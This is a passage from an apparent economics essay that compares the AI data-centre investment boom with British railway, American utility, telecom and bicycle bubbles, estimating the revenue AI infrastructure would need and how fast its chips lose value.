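| US telecoms, 1990s | About 0.8% of GDP a year, 1996–2003 | About $2 trillion in share value | Fibre-optic networks that filled up later |

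British investors could buy railway shares for a small deposit, and the company then called for the rest in instalments. Many had signed up for more than they could pay, so when prices fell they had to sell other assets to meet the calls. The lines they paid for were more than half as long as the modern British network.

American utilities had a different weakness. Startup Daily's *If you think AI is being overhyped, check out what happened* describes how a handful of holding companies controlled 80 per cent of the electricity supply and sold the public shares in much the same businesses under several names. When Samuel Insull's group went bankrupt in 1932, 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders lost everything. But the main index of American industrial shares also fell by almost 90 per cent between 1929 and 1932, so most of the loss on utilities is weak evidence that electricity was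 overhyped. Utilities generated more power in 1935 than in 1929.

Telecom companies helped cause the overinvestment in their industry by repeating a false claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would be more than twelvefold growth in a year. For most of the period, traffic was doubling roughly once a year. Forecasts of electricity demand were also wrong at about the same time. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026), says that computing use rose twentyfold while the electricity it consumed less than doubled, because computers became more efficient.

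He sees something similar in the plans for AI. Developers file duplicate requests for power with several utilities and build wherever they can get it soonest. Texas is considering requests for more than five times the peak capacity of its grid. The number of announced data centres is therefore a poor measure of how much will be built.

### Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared dozens of technologies to find out why only some produced speculative bubbles. They identified four conditions, which they score on a combined scale from 0 to 8.

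| Condition | How it feeds a bubble | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about how the technology will make money | Nobody can prove that a high share price is wrong | Strong: it is unclear how much of the benefit AI companies will keep |
| "Pure play" companies that depend on the one technology | Investors can bet on the technology directly | Partial: Nvidia and Anthropic qualify, but the largest spenders have other businesses |
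| Inexperienced investors | They have less knowledge with which to resist a good story | Strong: anyone with a phone can buy shares, and many people own AI companies through a pension fund |
| A simple, persuasive story | Many people come to hold the same belief at once | Very strong: machines will do most human work |

Goldfarb told *Wired* in late 2025 that AI scored the full 8. That seems slightly high. *Data Center Demand Booming, but Supply Is Facing Constraints* (Daneman, 2026) quotes the economist Shane Greenstein, who points out that a few large firms dominate this boom, while the dot-com boom brought huge numbers of independent start-ups. Shareholders in Microsoft or Alphabet also own a stake in office software or a search engine, which would keep earning money if AI did not. But the AI boom is becoming more like the dot-com boom as those firms borrow more and companies such as Anthropic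 prepare to sell shares to the public.

The scale predicts how share prices will behave, and a high score should not count against the technology. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu and colleagues, found that about 73 per cent of 51 major innovations had bubbles, and that more radical innovations tended to have larger ones.

### What AI would have to earn

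Van Nieuwerburgh has estimated how much revenue would justify building American data centres. According to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), his October version assumes nearly $9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, adding 188 gigawatts of capacity. To earn a 10 per cent return before any borrowing, that capacity would need about $3.55 trillion of revenue a year once it was fully running. Some reports wrongly present this figure as a target for 2032.

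The calculation can be followed for a single data centre. A typical 200-megawatt site costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is computing equipment and $2.6 billion is buildings and power supply. The yearly payment that recovers a cost *C* over *n* years, with a return of *r* a year, is

payment = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At 10 per cent, equipment that lasts six years requires $1.29 billion a year. Buildings and power supply add $0.28 billion if they last thirty years (an assumption made here for illustration). In Van Nieuwerburgh's central case, half of revenue goes on running costs, so the site needs revenue of about $3.1 billion a year. Scaling this up to 188 gigawatts gives $2.9 trillion, so his model evidently includes costs that this calculation leaves out.

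The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If running costs were two-thirds of revenue instead of half, the requirement would rise to $5.38 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of total investment also rose from $8.2 trillion in March to $10.3 trillion in September, then fell to about $9 trillion. The latest figure equals 3.2 per cent of US GDP a year, which is more than in any of the American booms he compares it with, but less than half the share of GDP that Britain spent on railways in 1847.

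The consultants Bain & Company made a simpler estimate for the whole world. According to The National's *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (2026), Bain expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach up to $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. Cloud companies usually invest about a quarter of their revenue, so that spending would require $6 trillion in revenue. Existing kinds of AI service might bring in up to $1.8 trillion, and the other $4.2 trillion would have to come from products that hardly exist yet, such as factory robots. The estimate's weak point is that the ratio of a quarter is based on established businesses. If AI companies could invest half of their revenue, they would need only $3 trillion. Bain's previous estimate of the revenue needed was $2 trillion by 2030, according to interest.co.nz, so the gap depends heavily on how much investment Bain expects.

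JP Morgan estimated that it would take productivity growth of 3 to 5 per cent a year in the United States for ten years to justify the share price of a single chipmaker, Nvidia, The Indian Express reported. The Congressional Budget Office expects 1.75 per cent. After ten years at JP Morgan's rates, output per hour would be 13 to 37 per cent above the official forecast. Productivity grew at about 3 per cent a year during the computer boom, which lasted nine years, and it has not grown at close to 5 per cent a year for a decade since the Second World War.

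### What AI earns and spends now

The figures for spending are firmer than those for income.

| Measure | Amount | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, 2025 | More than $400 billion | From the companies' accounts; covers more than AI |
| The same, 2026 | More than $800 billion | Projection |
| OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unaudited, from unnamed sources |
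| Anthropic's annualised revenue, 2026 | About $60 billion | Unaudited, and described as a rumour |
| Anthropic's planned spending in the coming years | $518 billion | From a share prospectus that Reuters had seen |

The revenue figure for OpenAI comes from Axios and the one for Anthropic from interest.co.nz. Such figures are usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so they far exceed what a fast-growing company has actually received. Anthropic's planned spending is more than a hundred times its 2025 revenue, so that revenue must have been less than $5.2 billion.

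On these figures, taken at face value, the two companies' revenue would have to grow by about 74 per cent a year for six years to reach $3.55 trillion. In September CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* gave Van Nieuwerburgh's own estimate as roughly 80 per cent, starting from about $100 billion. Both estimates are somewhat too pessimistic because they leave out AI sales by Google, Microsoft and others. But some of the revenue comes from inside the industry. Chipmakers invest in AI companies, which spend the money on chips, and cloud providers fund start-ups that rent their servers. Ultimately, only money from customers outside the industry can repay the investment.

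The five companies' capital spending was on course in 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, so they increasingly rely on outside funding. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta financed Hyperion, a $30 billion data centre. A separate company owns the site and borrowed $27 billion to build it. Meta will rent it from 2029 in four-year terms. Meta can leave at the end of any term, but must then make up the difference if the site sells for less than a guaranteed price. None of this yet appears as debt in Meta's accounts. If the site lost a tenth of its value, the owners would lose their entire $3 billion, and the lenders would depend on Meta's guarantee to cover any further loss.

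AI also may not be able to earn $3.55 trillion just by making the economy larger. Kshirsagar (2026), in *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?*, quotes three scenarios from Anthropic's economists for what AI will add to US GDP in 2030: $540 billion, $2.8 trillion and $10.9 trillion. Even the middle figure is less than the revenue Van Nieuwerburgh's investors need a few years later, and AI companies could not keep the whole gain. Sales abroad would help, but otherwise much of the money would have to come from existing spending, especially the roughly $16 trillion a year that American employers spend on labour.

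### What a crash or a boom would prove

If American data centres end up earning $2 trillion a year instead of $3.55 trillion, AI would still be among the largest industries in the country, with revenue about fifteen times what OpenAI and Anthropic take in now. Yet the 200-megawatt site described above would make only about $0.9 billion a year after running costs, or $5.3 billion over six years, which is less than the $5.6 billion its owners had paid for the equipment. Share prices would collapse, and journalists would probably call AI a failure.

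A crash in AI investment would show that investors had paid too much, but whether the technology was minor would depend on how people used it afterwards. When telecoms companies went bankrupt after 2000, internet traffic kept growing, helped by cheap capacity. If AI companies failed and the price of using their models halved, rising use would suggest that investors had overpaid for a useful technology, as they did with fibre. If data centres stood idle even at the lower price, that would be much better evidence that people had overrated AI itself.

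A boom also doesn't prove that a technology is important. In early 1896 the shares of British bicycle makers more than tripled, and hundreds of new bicycle companies followed. By the end of 1898 the shares had lost about three-quarters of their peak value. The bicycle improved many people's lives, but few people now rank it with the railway. AI companies could also earn their 10 per cent by taking over people's existing work and doing it at slightly lower cost, which would move a lot of income from workers to shareholders and add little to output.

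### How long chips last, compared with track

People who expect a crash often take comfort in the fact that railway investors lost their money but the country kept the railways. The economist Diane Coyle told The Indian Express that a bust is acceptable as long as it leaves the infrastructure needed for later productivity gains, which have usually taken 10 to 50 years. The comparison with AI is weak on this point because most of the money goes into equipment that does not last.

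Much of the cost of a Victorian railway went into land, cuttings, bridges and tunnels, many of which trains still use, although companies had to replace the iron rails as they wore out. Fibre also lasted. A cable laid in 2000 could lie unused for ten years and then carry far more data than its builders had planned, because engineers only had to change the electronics at each end. In an AI data centre, about two-thirds of the cost is computing equipment, which the large cloud companies expect to use for five or six years. Kshirsagar questions even that. A chip may still work after six years, but newer ones do more with the same electricity, so an owner with a limited power supply gains by replacing it.

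Changing the life of the equipment in the earlier calculation, with everything else the same, gives the revenue that a 200-megawatt site would need.

| Life of the equipment | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $5.1 billion |
| 6 years | $3.1 billion |
| 30 years, like the building | $1.7 billion |

If chips lasted as long as the buildings around them, the site would need just over half as much revenue. If they lasted only three years, it would need about 60 per cent more. Van Nieuwerburgh's full model gives almost the same increase, with the revenue needed nationally rising from $3.55 trillion to $5.7 trillion.

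The railway parallel supports the warning that AI investors may build too much and lose their money, since that risk depends on optimism and borrowing rather than on how long the asset lasts. It gives much less support to the hope that what they build will remain useful after a crash, because chips don't last as long as railways. If AI took forty years to pay off, as electricity did in American factories, owners would have to buy the chips about seven times before the main gains arrived. The buildings, power connections and trained models would still be there after a crash, and the models cost almost nothing to copy.

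Unused fibre held down prices for years because it remained usable. Chips have a shorter life, so if AI companies stopped buying them, most of any surplus would be obsolete within about six years, and the companies still in business could charge more.
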